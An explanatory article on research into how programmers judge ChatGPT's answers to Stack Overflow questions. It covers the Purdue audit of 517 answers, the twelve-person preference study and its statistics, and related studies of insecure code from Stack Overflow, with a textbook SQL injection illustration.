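# Preference for well-written but incorrect chatbot answers to programming questions

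## How programmers get answers, and how answers are judged

When programmers compare a chatbot's answer to a programming question with a human one, they sometimes choose the chatbot's even though it is wrong. The best-known study of this is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, in which Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) had twelve programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the website Stack Overflow. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time and the human answer the rest of the time. Some of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When the researchers asked why, participants said the answers were complete and well phrased. They also overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time.

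Related experiments have studied code assistants, which are AI tools that write or complete code in an editor or a separate window. In one experiment at Stanford University, people who had an assistant wrote less secure code than people who didn't, but were more confident that their code was secure.

### A public answer and a private one

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky started Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, in 2008. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) describes how it works. A registered user posts a question with a title, a body and a few topic tags. Other users write answers, often several to a question. Users vote each answer up or down, and its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Users earn reputation points for good questions and useful answers, and these points roughly measure how much the community trusts them.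 Anyone with more than 2,000 points can edit other people's posts, and the site records every change.

Readers can also leave comments under an answer, and much of the fault-finding happens there. Shanto and colleagues describe a January 2011 answer to a question about the programming language Python. Its code relied on a module called `compiler`, which Python 3 no longer supports. A reader pointed this out in a comment in December 2018 and named the replacement, but the answer itself didn't change until September 2022. For almost four years, the correction appeared only below the faulty code, where a hurried reader could miss it. Many comments ask for such improvements, but only about 5 percent lead to a matching edit, according to a count by Soni and Nadi that Shanto and colleagues cite.

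The person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it solved the problem. Stack Overflow's *Why Can't I Accept My Own Answer?* (2008) described acceptance as an optional, informal thank-you and warned that the community might not agree with the asker's choice. Most of Stack Overflow's sister sites pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, but Stack Overflow does not. Votes are not fully independent of acceptance. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025) cites work by Gantayat and colleagues in which acceptance drew later votes towards the accepted answer, even when another answer had scored as well or better beforehand. It also cites Meng and colleagues, who found that accepted marks, scores and reputation had misled users into taking insecure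 advice.

For each question, Kabir and colleagues compared a single chatbot reply with an accepted human answer, which had already satisfied at least one person who had the problem.

Someone who puts the same question to a chatbot gets one answer within seconds and can ask a follow-up at once. The answer has no score and no other answers beside it to compare. Nobody else reads it, so a stranger who knows that `compiler` is gone can't object. If the answer is bad, the next person with the same question finds no record of the mistake and may well get the same one. Stack Overflow's 2022 ban on ChatGPT answers applied to its public site and did not affect private chats.

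Programmers have moved towards asking chatbots privately. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said they used AI tools in the site's yearly survey rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. These figures may not hold for all developers, because respondents choose to take part and, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions, frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Over the same years, users posted far fewer questions on the site, and by June 2026 the monthly number was less than 1 percent of its 2014 peak. In February 2026 the site also released a redesign that invites experience and recommendations alongside the "single right answer" (Stack Overflow, 2026). The older studies compare chatbots with the site as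 it was before these changes.

A chatbot's answer comes from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities. This favours true statements to the extent that people often write them, but no step in the procedure checks facts or runs code. Where the training text contains an error, or contains little about an obscure library, the most likely continuation may be a plausible name for a function that does not exist. The same process produces true and false sentences, so the false ones read just as smoothly, whereas a person who is guessing often sounds unsure. Kabir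 and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that such fabricated text is hard to recognise, especially for readers without expertise. Developers usually train chatbots further on people's ratings of answers. Some newer assistants also run code before replying, which removes part of the problem.

### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

Suppose a programmer runs a small blog with several authors and asks: "A visitor types an author's name into a search box. How do I get that author's published posts from the database, newest first?" A sound answer in Python might be:

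```python
rows = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM posts WHERE published = 1 AND author = ? ORDER BY posted DESC",
    (name,),
).fetchall()
```

The part in quotation marks is SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The question mark is a placeholder for the name the visitor typed, and `DESC` puts the latest post first.

An answer that ended in `fetch_all()` would fail because no such function exists here. Python would stop with an error message that names the missing function, so anyone who tried the code would find out immediately.

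If the answer leaves out `DESC` instead, the code runs but lists the oldest post first. A quick test reveals this only if it uses an author with more than one post and the tester checks the dates.

A third answer might drop the question mark and glue the visitor's text straight into the query, as `"... AND author = '" + name + "' ORDER BY posted DESC"`. For nearly every name this returns exactly the right posts. But a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the meaning of the query: the condition is now true of every row, and the page shows all the posts on the blog, unpublished drafts included. This is SQL injection, which Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, define as a failure that lets user input act as SQL when it should only be data. It is an example of a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use even if the code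 does its ordinary job. A quick test misses it because a quick test checks the ordinary job. (A tester who tried the name O'Brien would be lucky, since the apostrophe makes the query crash.)

In the last case, the code is the sound version above, but the explanation next to it is wrong. The question mark protects the database because the database receives the query and the name separately and never reads the name as SQL. According to the explanation, the question mark works by deleting apostrophes from the name. Testing this program won't reveal the error, because the code is correct. The harm comes later, when a reader who believed the explanation deletes apostrophes by hand in another program and assumes that program is safe.

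So a programmer who pastes in an answer and tries it once will usually catch the first kind of mistake but rarely the last two. Researchers have to check more thoroughly. Jost and colleagues had two people independently read each of 159 programs, once for function and again for vulnerabilities, and then ran two automatic scanners to find what the readers had missed. Kabir and colleagues labelled each sentence of ChatGPT's answers for errors in concepts, terminology and code, so an answer with working code could still count as incorrect. A third of their question types were conceptual ("what is the difference between these two things?"), and answers to those may contain no code to run.

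### Preference, rating, use and confidence

Studies of how people judge answers measure at least four things, which newspaper summaries tend to conflate. To measure preference, researchers show a person two answers and ask which one they would rather have. The choice depends on the alternative, and someone may sensibly prefer a flawed answer that explains the problem to a correct one that is a single line of unexplained code. A correctness rating applies to one answer by itself. Use means whether the code ends up in the person's program. Confidence, in the experiments on code assistants, means how sure people are that their own finished work functions or is secure.

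Kabir and colleagues' two headline figures are easy to confuse. The 35 percent is a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the chatbot's answer. The 39 percent is an overlooked-error rate, the share of wrong chatbot answers in which people missed the error. Neither is the share of wrong answers that people preferred, and that share can't be calculated from the two. For example, a hypothetical reader compares ten pairs of answers, and the chatbot is wrong in five. The reader misses the error in two of those five, and prefers the chatbot's answer in three pairs, all of them pairs where it was right. That reader has an overlooked-error rate of 40 percent and a preference rate of 30 percent, but never preferred a wrong answer. Another reader with the same two rates could have preferred a wrong answer three times.

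People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 percent of daily users trusted AI in the company's 2025 survey, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. A survey can't establish whether trust or use comes first, and an earlier experiment on Android programmers showed that people also use things they don't trust.

### A precedent with human answers

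Six years before ChatGPT, *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested whether where programmers look things up affects the security of their code. The same team describes the experiment in a magazine article (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017). They brought 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, into a laboratory and assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could use only Stack Overflow, one only the official Android documentation, one only two books, and one any source. Everyone got the same four tasks, including storing a user's login details on the phone, and had 20 to 30 minutes for each. Each task had at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that worked equally well, and the researchers checked beforehand that every source contained a secure one. The instructions did not mention security.

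Stack Overflow was good for getting things to work. Its group produced functioning code for 67 percent of tasks, against 40 percent for the official documentation. For security the order reversed:

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Of these, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51.4%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73.0%) |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (85.7%) |

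The gaps between Stack Overflow and both the documentation and the books were statistically significant, but the gap with free choice was not.

The percentages need careful reading because the researchers scored security only for code that worked. The documentation and Stack Overflow groups, which were almost the same size, each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, compared with three from the documentation group. Stack Overflow may have led people astray, or it may have helped people who would otherwise have finished nothing, while those who finished with only the documentation were the abler programmers. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, the insecure programs worked, so they would have passed a quick test. The book group produced the most solutions that were both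 working and secure, with 27, but when people could choose their sources freely, only one opened a book.

The four measures gave different results here too. Participants were more likely to call the books and the official documentation correct than Stack Overflow, yet those with a free choice often read the documentation for a while and then, as time ran short, pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow. One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Participants' judgments of whether they had got each task right matched the researchers' scoring only loosely, with agreement of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although participants were thinking aloud as instructed, they never mentioned security in 79 percent of tasks. The 14 professionals in the sample finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their working code was no more secure.

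The answers themselves were part of the cause. Of the 41 relevant Stack Overflow pages that participants visited, 20 contained ready-made code, and on ten of those all of the code was insecure. Only three of the ten included any discussion of the risk. Pages with insecure code still had a median of 14 upvotes in total.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android applications for security-related code from Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4 percent of the applications, and 97.9 percent of those contained at least one insecure snippet.

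## What was wrong with 517 ChatGPT answers, and how they read

The comparison with twelve programmers was part of a larger study by Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University. They had first checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found at least one error in 52 percent of the answers. They released this audit as a preprint, *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), and published the final version in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

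### Choosing the questions and labelling the answers

The questions came from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's public data. The researchers kept only questions with an accepted answer, ranked them by views, and took some from the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth. They split each band into questions posted before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and later ones. A program then sorted the questions by title into conceptual questions, how-to questions and debugging questions, in which people ask why their code fails. The program was right only 78 percent of the time, so the researchers checked the types by hand and removed questions that didn't fit. They ended up with roughly equal numbers in each group.

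Two of the researchers then pasted each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the first reply without asking follow-up questions. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, but they asked each question only once because, they explain, five attempts per question would have meant five times as much labelling.

The same two researchers read the answers sentence by sentence and labelled them from a shared list, with labels such as "wrong logic" or "redundant". To judge correctness, they compared each answer with the accepted one and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. An answer was correct only if no sentence in it had an error. It was comprehensive if it covered every part of the question and of the solution, and concise if it had no repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary detail.

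On a trial set of 20 answers, the two labellers' agreement was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote and merged labels, and reached 0.79 on ten of the same answers. On 20 new answers they reached 0.83, the figure usually quoted for the study. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so a single person judged most of the 517. The whole process took about 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer.

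### The errors

Of the 517 answers, 52 percent were incorrect, 77 percent were verbose and 78 percent were inconsistent with the human answer. On the other hand, 65 percent were comprehensive. (The preprint counts 248 correct and 259 incorrect answers, which makes only 507. With 269 incorrect answers the percentages work out, so 259 is probably a misprint.)

If 65 percent of the answers were comprehensive and 52 percent were incorrect, at least 17 percent were both. So at least about a third of the incorrect answers covered every part of the question. A reader who took completeness as a sign of quality would have had no reason to doubt them.

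The 78 percent for inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, because an answer could differ from the human answer and still be correct. ChatGPT often offered several solutions where the human answer had one, and almost half of its correct debugging answers used different logic or a different library to get the same result. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 26 percent of all the answers were inconsistent but correct.

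Kabir and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. An answer could contain more than one kind, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column gives them as approximate shares of all 517 answers.

| Kind of error | What it means | Share of incorrect answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The answer mistakes what the question is about | 54% | 28% |
| Factual | The answer contains a false statement, such as an invented link | 36% | 19% |
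| Code | The code fails or gives the wrong result | 28% | 15% |
| Terminology | The answer misuses a technical term | 12% | 6% |

ChatGPT's answer to the file-upload question is an example of a conceptual error. Someone wrote that "the file upload area" of a website, where visitors choose a file, was not working, and included the page's HTML and JavaScript. ChatGPT's answer discussed how to set the file's path, how to find the file on the computer, and the browser's rules for requests between websites. The human answer was to give the file field in the HTML a suitable `id`, a name that JavaScript can use to find it. ChatGPT's suggestions could all apply to a different upload problem. A programmer who tried them would have lost time, but would have noticed that the upload area still did not work.

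Another example, from the paper's appendix, concerns a beginner's program in C++. The program stores ten numbers in positions 0 to 9. It repeatedly asks the user for a position and a new value, and it should stop if the position is out of range. Instead it crashed. Reduced to the two lines that matter, it looked like this:

```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10)  { /* store the value at position i */ }
if (i < 0 || i >= 10)  { /* print "Index out of range" and stop */ }
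```

In C++, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Every whole number is at least 0 or less than 10, so the first condition is always true. If the user types 5000, the program tries to store a value at position 5000 before it reaches the check on the second line. The human answer pointed this out and replaced `||` with `&&` in the first line.

ChatGPT's answer made the same replacement in the second line, which had been fine. The new condition, `i < 0 && i >= 10`, can never be true, because no number is both below 0 and at least 10. ChatGPT noted at the end of the answer that this combination "is not possible", but didn't conclude that the change was wrong. With this change, the program would still write to positions that don't exist, and would also lose its only way of stopping. Typing one invalid position into the program would have revealed the mistake. Yet the answer named a specific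 line, gave a reason and supplied replacement code, much as a good answer would.

Among the code errors, 48 percent were wrong logic and 39 percent were wrong uses of a library or function, including functions that did not exist. Another 11 percent were incomplete code. Only 2 percent were syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language. Programming tools flag syntax errors automatically, but not wrong logic.

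Kabir and colleagues misread these percentages in their discussion section, where they write that 98 percent of ChatGPT's code examples were syntactically correct and that 48 percent had incorrect logic. Their results section gives both numbers as shares of the code errors, not of all the code examples, most of which may have been fine.

### Padding

The most common fault in the verbose answers was redundancy, with 46 percent restating the question or repeating themselves. A third had excess information, such as long definitions, and 22 percent had irrelevant information, which the researchers saw more often in answers with conceptual errors. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, while the human answers averaged 214 and varied in length almost three times as much.

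The paper illustrates verbosity with a JavaScript question in which someone listed three ways of checking whether a variable exists and asked which was best. The human answer named one and showed a line of code. ChatGPT's answer spent a paragraph on each, then advised the reader to use whichever was appropriate. It also wrongly stated that the first check, `if (elem)`, succeeds when the variable is zero, an empty string or undefined. The check fails in all three cases, and the previous sentence of the answer had correctly stated this for zero. A reader skimming the four paragraphs for a recommendation could easily miss the error.

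### Popular questions and old questions

ChatGPT did better on some groups of questions than on others:

| Group | Questions | Incorrect | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (top tenth by views) | 179 | 45% | 84% |
| Average popularity | 165 | 54% | 74% |
| Unpopular (bottom tenth) | 173 | 58% | 72% |
| Before ChatGPT's release | 266 | 47% | 83% |
| After ChatGPT's release | 251 | 58% | 71% |
| Debugging | 172 | 55% | 60% |
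| How-to | 170 | 53% | 87% |
| Conceptual | 175 | 52% | 84% |

The differences in error rate by popularity and by date were statistically significant. The differences by type of question were not.

Kabir and colleagues think ChatGPT was right more often where its training data contained more about the topic. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) supports this with programming puzzles from the websites Codeforces and Project Euler. GPT models were more likely to solve a puzzle if it appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This held only for puzzles from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

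If the same cutoff applied to the version of ChatGPT in the audit, the "before" group included more than a year of questions that the model could not have seen. Splitting the questions at September 2021 might have produced a wider gap. For the oldest questions, the accepted answer may have been in the training data. Another reason popularity could matter is that a question many people share tends to be general, while an unpopular one may depend on the details of one person's program and be harder for anyone to answer.

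Verbosity ran the other way. Answers to popular and older questions had fewer errors but more padding, so padding was a poor warning sign.

### How the answers read

For the language analysis the researchers took another 2,000 questions at random and collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of the model that OpenAI sold to software developers. They ran these and the human answers through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a commercial program that measures how often a text uses words from fixed categories. "Perhaps", for instance, belongs to the tentative words. For each category they calculated a relative difference:

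relative difference = (ChatGPT's average frequency − human average frequency) ÷ human average frequency

So if human answers used 20 words from a category per thousand, and ChatGPT's used 24, the relative difference would be +20 percent. A minus sign means that the category was more common in the human answers. These are some of the results:

| Category | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Words of cause ("because") | +23.9% |
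| Analytic style | +20.7% |
| Clout (confident, influential style) | +13.0% |
| Positive emotion | +2.1% (not significant) |
| Certainty ("always") | −4.2% (not significant) |
| Words about risk | −7.1% (not significant) |
| Tentative words ("perhaps") | −10.2% |
| Negative emotion | −34.5% |
| Informal language | −54.0% |
| Fillers ("I mean") | −82.9% |

ChatGPT's answers were more formal and analytic than the human answers, and they used more explanatory words. The researchers often saw phrases like "this will certainly fix it" in ChatGPT's answers, whereas the human answers had "btw" and "I guess". ChatGPT's answers sounded confident partly because they hedged less. They didn't use words like "always" more than the human answers did, and if anything used them slightly less.

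The difference in words about risk between human and ChatGPT answers was small enough to be chance, so it doesn't support Kabir and colleagues' conclusion that human answers warn of side effects more often. The large percentages at the bottom of the table also need some caution, because they are relative differences and don't show how common each category was. Fillers, for example, may have been rare in human answers and even rarer in ChatGPT's.

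To compare sentiment, the researchers classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative, using a language model that other people had trained on several thousand hand-labelled Stack Overflow posts. It classed 85 percent of ChatGPT's answers as positive, compared with 73 percent of the accepted human answers. Only 2 of ChatGPT's 2,000 answers and 21 of the human ones were negative, so the two sets differed mainly in how many answers were positive rather than neutral.

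The researchers labelled only the 517 answers for errors and used a separate set for the language analysis, so that analysis can't show whether ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded any more or less confident than its right ones. It also doesn't measure whether the style persuaded anyone. The evidence on that comes from the twelve programmers.

### What the 52 percent measures

An answer counted as incorrect if it misused a single term, just as it did if it solved the wrong problem. But leaving out every answer with a terminology error would lower the error rate only from 52 to about 46 percent, even if those answers had no other fault. The effect of factual errors is harder to judge, because some ruin an answer while others, like the one about `if (elem)`, appear only in a side remark, and the published percentages don't separate the two.

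A bigger problem is that the human answers served as the reference and nobody labelled them sentence by sentence, so the audit gives no human error rate to compare with the 52 percent. That rate would not have been zero. *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019) cites research that compared code on Stack Overflow with common practice on GitHub and found possible misuse of library functions in 31 percent of posts. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4 percent of the obsolete answers it examined had probably been obsolete when they were posted, and that only 20.5 percent were ever updated. Neither study measured errors in accepted answers specifically, so their figures can't substitute for the missing error rate. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI* (2023) reports a comparison that scored both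 kinds of answer, in which the human answers scored 10 percent higher overall.

The 52 percent also depends on the mix of questions. The researchers gave popular and unpopular questions almost equal weight, although the popular ones averaged about 28,750 views each and the unpopular ones 42. An average weighted by views would be close to the 45 percent for popular questions. But people with a popular question can usually find the answer on Stack Overflow. For someone with a problem nobody has posted about, the 58 percent for recent or unpopular questions may be a better guide to how this version of ChatGPT performed.

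These findings apply only to ChatGPT's first reply. The programmer who got the useless advice about file paths might have got a better answer by writing back that the upload area wasn't visible at all. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a follow-up doesn't guarantee an improvement.

After OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, the researchers tested it on 21 questions picked at random from those that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 answered 6 correctly and 15 incorrectly, with similar kinds of errors. The researchers took this to mean that the rate of inaccuracy was still high. But because they tested only questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, 15 out of 21 isn't GPT-4's error rate on the full set. If GPT-4 had also got right everything that GPT-3.5 got right, that rate would have been around 37 percent, though an estimate from only 21 questions is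 very rough. The researchers also didn't put the same questions to GPT-3.5 again, and since its answers vary, it might have got a few right the second time.

The 52 percent is the error rate of a free model from 2022–23, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often current chatbots are wrong. Newer models still pad their answers, though. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.4, on questions about hardware design in *When LLMs Over-Answer*. Engineers judged 69 percent of the models' answers verbose, compared with 6 percent of the human ones.

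## Twelve programmers choose between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

The audit counted the errors in ChatGPT's answers and measured their style, but did not involve readers. Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to read some of these answers alongside the human ones, rate both and say which they preferred.

### The participants and the task

The researchers found the participants, nine men and three women, by word of mouth. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer in industry. On a five-step scale from novice to expert, eight called themselves proficient at programming, three competent and one a beginner. Most knew Stack Overflow better than ChatGPT. Nine used Stack Overflow "very often" or "all the time", while three used ChatGPT very often and four had never used it.

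From the 517 questions in the audit, the researchers picked eight at random, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. Three were about JavaScript, two about HTML and CSS (the languages that define a web page's content and appearance), and one each about C++, PHP and Python. Each question had its own page in an online survey, and on every page the participant went through the same steps:

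1. Rate your own knowledge of the topic.
2. Read the question and one answer, and rate the answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness.
3. Read the other answer and rate it in the same way.
4. Choose the answer you prefer.
5. Guess which answer a machine wrote.
6. Say which answer is incorrect: the first, the second or neither.
7. Rate how confident you are.

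For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in random order. Both had the same font, text size and code formatting so that their appearance wouldn't reveal the source. The researchers encouraged participants to check the answers and let them run code, search the web and read documentation, but watched to make sure that nobody consulted Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Participants could skip questions on unfamiliar topics, and they didn't have to finish all eight.

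All participants used their full 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, for a total of 56 comparisons. They had roughly four minutes per comparison to read a question and two answers, do any checking and respond to 13 survey items. In the audit, the researchers had needed about 25 minutes for a single answer.

The study therefore measured what programmers notice in a fairly quick reading. The task was easier than ordinary work in that participants had to say explicitly which answer was wrong, but harder in that the problems belonged to other people, so participants had no project of their own in which a bad answer would visibly fail.

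### What they chose

Participants preferred the human answer 65.18 percent of the time and ChatGPT's answer 34.82 percent of the time. Their average ratings also favoured the human answers on everything except comprehensiveness:

| Rated from 1 to 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

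The differences in correctness, usefulness and conciseness were statistically significant, but the small difference in comprehensiveness was not. ChatGPT's average rating for correctness was slightly above the middle of the scale, even though most of its answers in the survey contained an error.

Participants failed to identify the incorrect answers 39.34 percent of the time. Guessing at random among the three options (the first answer, the second or neither) would have failed about 67 percent of the time, so participants did clearly better than chance. The 39.34 percent includes both cases where participants found nothing wrong with either answer and cases where they blamed the human one. The survey had no option for saying that both answers were wrong.

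Although the answers were formatted uniformly, participants correctly guessed which one a machine had written 80.75 percent of the time and guessed incorrectly 14.25 percent of the time. The paper doesn't account for the remaining 5 percent. Ten of the 12 said they had judged by the language, such as how formal it was, and seven by the length. Six mentioned the writing style, which one described as "good grammar" and another as a "header, body, summary format". Five had noticed mistakes they thought a person wouldn't make, and five had looked for tricks that only an experienced programmer would know.

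Kabir and colleagues concealed the sources so that participants' opinions of ChatGPT wouldn't affect their judgments. This protection was weak, because participants guessed the source correctly four times out of five. The survey also asked on every page which answer came from a machine, so from the second page on, participants knew that each pair included one. Recognising ChatGPT's answer may have led some participants to mark it down and others to judge it more leniently. The study can't show which happened more often.

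### How many wrong answers they preferred

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27 percent were incorrect. This can sound as if participants were drawn to errors, or as if three quarters of their choices were bad. But the figure leaves out all the comparisons in which they preferred the human answer. To get the share of all comparisons that ended in a preference for a wrong chatbot answer, one has to multiply it by the preference rate:

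0.3482 × 0.7727 ≈ 0.27

Participants preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27 percent of comparisons, or roughly 15 of 56. In the rest, they preferred either the human answer or a correct ChatGPT answer.

The 77 percent should be compared with how common wrong answers were overall. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, or 62.5 percent. If a participant had chosen by tossing a coin each time, about 62.5 percent of the ChatGPT answers they picked would also have been wrong. The participants' actual figure was about 15 percentage points higher.

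That gap is based on about 20 choices. If 20 ChatGPT answers were picked at random, 12 or 13 would be wrong on average, and about 15 of the ones participants chose were wrong. Random picking would produce 15 or more wrong answers about 18 percent of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

(The exact number of choices is uncertain. The published 34.82 percent of 56 comparisons comes to 19.5, which isn't a whole number, while 77.27 percent is exactly 17 out of 22. Some of the percentages may be averages of each participant's own rate. If participants did choose ChatGPT 22 times, they preferred a wrong answer in 30 percent of comparisons instead of 27.)

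If the 56 comparisons had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the eight questions, they would divide up roughly like this:

| | ChatGPT wrong | ChatGPT right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred ChatGPT's answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Preferred the human answer | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 35 | 21 | 56 |

On these numbers, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 43 percent of the comparisons where it was wrong, but only 24 percent of those where it was right. One would expect the opposite from people trying to pick the correct answer. However, the 24 percent figure is based on just three questions. The human answers to those three may have been unusually good, which would have given participants a sound reason to prefer them even though ChatGPT was also right.

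The assumption about the mix may also be wrong. All participants saw the questions in the same order, and most ran out of time before the end, so the early questions probably got more ratings than the later ones. Each question could get at most 12 ratings, so the three questions that ChatGPT answered correctly could account for anywhere from 0 to 36 of the 56 comparisons. ChatGPT's answer could then have been wrong in anywhere from 36 to 100 percent of the comparisons. If the wrong answers came early and made up 80 percent of the comparisons, 77 percent would be slightly less than a coin toss would give. Without the number of ratings for each question, nobody can tell whether participants leaned towards ChatGPT's wrong answers or away from them.

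Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that 12 is a small sample, but argue in the preprint that the 56 data points reduce the problem. They reduce it only partly, because five choices by one person reflect that person's tastes, and everyone read answers to the same eight questions. One unusually persuasive wrong answer among the five could account for much of the result.

The overall preference for human answers is more secure. If the 56 choices were independent, the margin of error around ChatGPT's 35 percent would be about 12 points, which still leaves it below half. The real margin is probably wider because the choices weren't independent, but human answers also did much better in the correctness ratings.

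Preferring an "incorrect" answer wasn't always a mistake either, since the audit counted an answer as incorrect even for a single misused term.

### The reasons they gave

After the survey, each participant had an interview of about ten minutes. The researchers went through the participant's responses with them and asked why they had preferred one answer to the other, how they had looked for errors, and why they had missed any errors they didn't catch. One researcher then read all 12 transcripts and grouped the statements into themes.

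These were the things that participants said had influenced their preferences:

| Factor | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 10 |
| Quality, such as conciseness or comprehensiveness | 8 |
| How insightful and informative the answer was | 6 |
| Language style | 6 |
| Format and appearance, such as highlighting | 5 |

The factors in the table apply to both kinds of answer, so they aren't all reasons for liking ChatGPT. Of the six people who mentioned language style, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured writing and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Five people mentioned appearance, even though the researchers had tried to make all the answers look alike.

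Seven of the 12 participants said they had believed ChatGPT's wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful, and the solutions complete and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. Two said they had trusted the wrong answers because ChatGPT imitated human answers so well.

Participants checked the answers mostly by reading. Ten said they had read through the answer and looked for flaws in its reasoning. Seven had searched the web for unfamiliar terms and concepts or had read the documentation. Four had compared the two answers to see which made more sense.

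According to the preprint, participants recognised an error only when it was obvious. When they would have needed documentation or a programming tool to confirm an error, they often missed it or underestimated how serious it was. Two participants even rated an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it to the human answer.

Ten of the twelve participants stressed that people should verify ChatGPT's answers before using them. They suggested that the answers include links to official documentation and a way to run the code on the spot.

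Six participants had blamed their lack of expertise, so the researchers tested whether people who knew more about a topic missed fewer errors. They found no significant relationship between participants' self-rated knowledge and their failures to identify the incorrect answer. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because participants judged their own expertise and missed so few errors that the test could have detected only a large effect. Participants could also skip topics they didn't know, so the study probably included few comparisons by people who knew almost nothing about the topic.

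### Whether style caused the choices

In the preprint, Kabir and colleagues conclude that users "get tricked by appearance". They write that polite, textbook-like language and comprehensiveness make even completely wrong answers seem correct. The interviews make this explanation plausible but can't establish it.

ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in content as well as style. A participant may have chosen one for its wording, or just as easily because it explained a concept that the human answer did not. The Purdue study could not separate these reasons because it did not compare polished and plain versions of a wrong answer with the same content. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning participants to read one version or the other. If those who read the polished version missed the error more often, the polish would be the cause.

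The participants also explained their choices after making them, and some explained an error after the researchers had told them about it. Someone who has just learned of a mistake may say the answer was well written because that was the real reason for their choice, or because it's the most obvious thing to say. People don't always know why they preferred something, even when they answer honestly.

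Other results from the same study don't fit the style explanation very well. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as the main factor in their preferences. If they were right, many of them chose wrong answers because they tried to pick the correct one and missed the error. Style might have made errors harder to notice, but so might the four-minute limit for each comparison.

Another reason to doubt that comprehensiveness caused the preference is that participants rated ChatGPT's answers and the human ones almost the same on it, at 3.98 and 3.89. However, these averages don't show whether ChatGPT's answers seemed more complete in the particular comparisons where participants preferred them.

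In the survey, ChatGPT also wrote in much the same manner whether its answers were right or wrong, but participants still preferred the human answer about two times in three. If the polish of its answers attracted them, other qualities of the human answers usually mattered more.

### How a minority preference became a general one

The researchers caused some of the confusion about this study. In the abstract of the preprint's second version, they wrote that users "still prefer ChatGPT's responses 39.34% of the time", and they repeated the figure in the introduction, rounded to 39 percent. But in the results section, the preference rate was 34.82 percent, and 39.34 percent was the rate at which participants overlooked errors. The corrected abstract in the final version gives 35 percent for preference and 39 percent for overlooked misinformation.

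By then, ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* and Tech Monitor had both reported the earlier figure, 39.34 percent, as the preference rate. The number appeared in the paper, and a reporter could have noticed the mistake only by comparing the abstract with the results.

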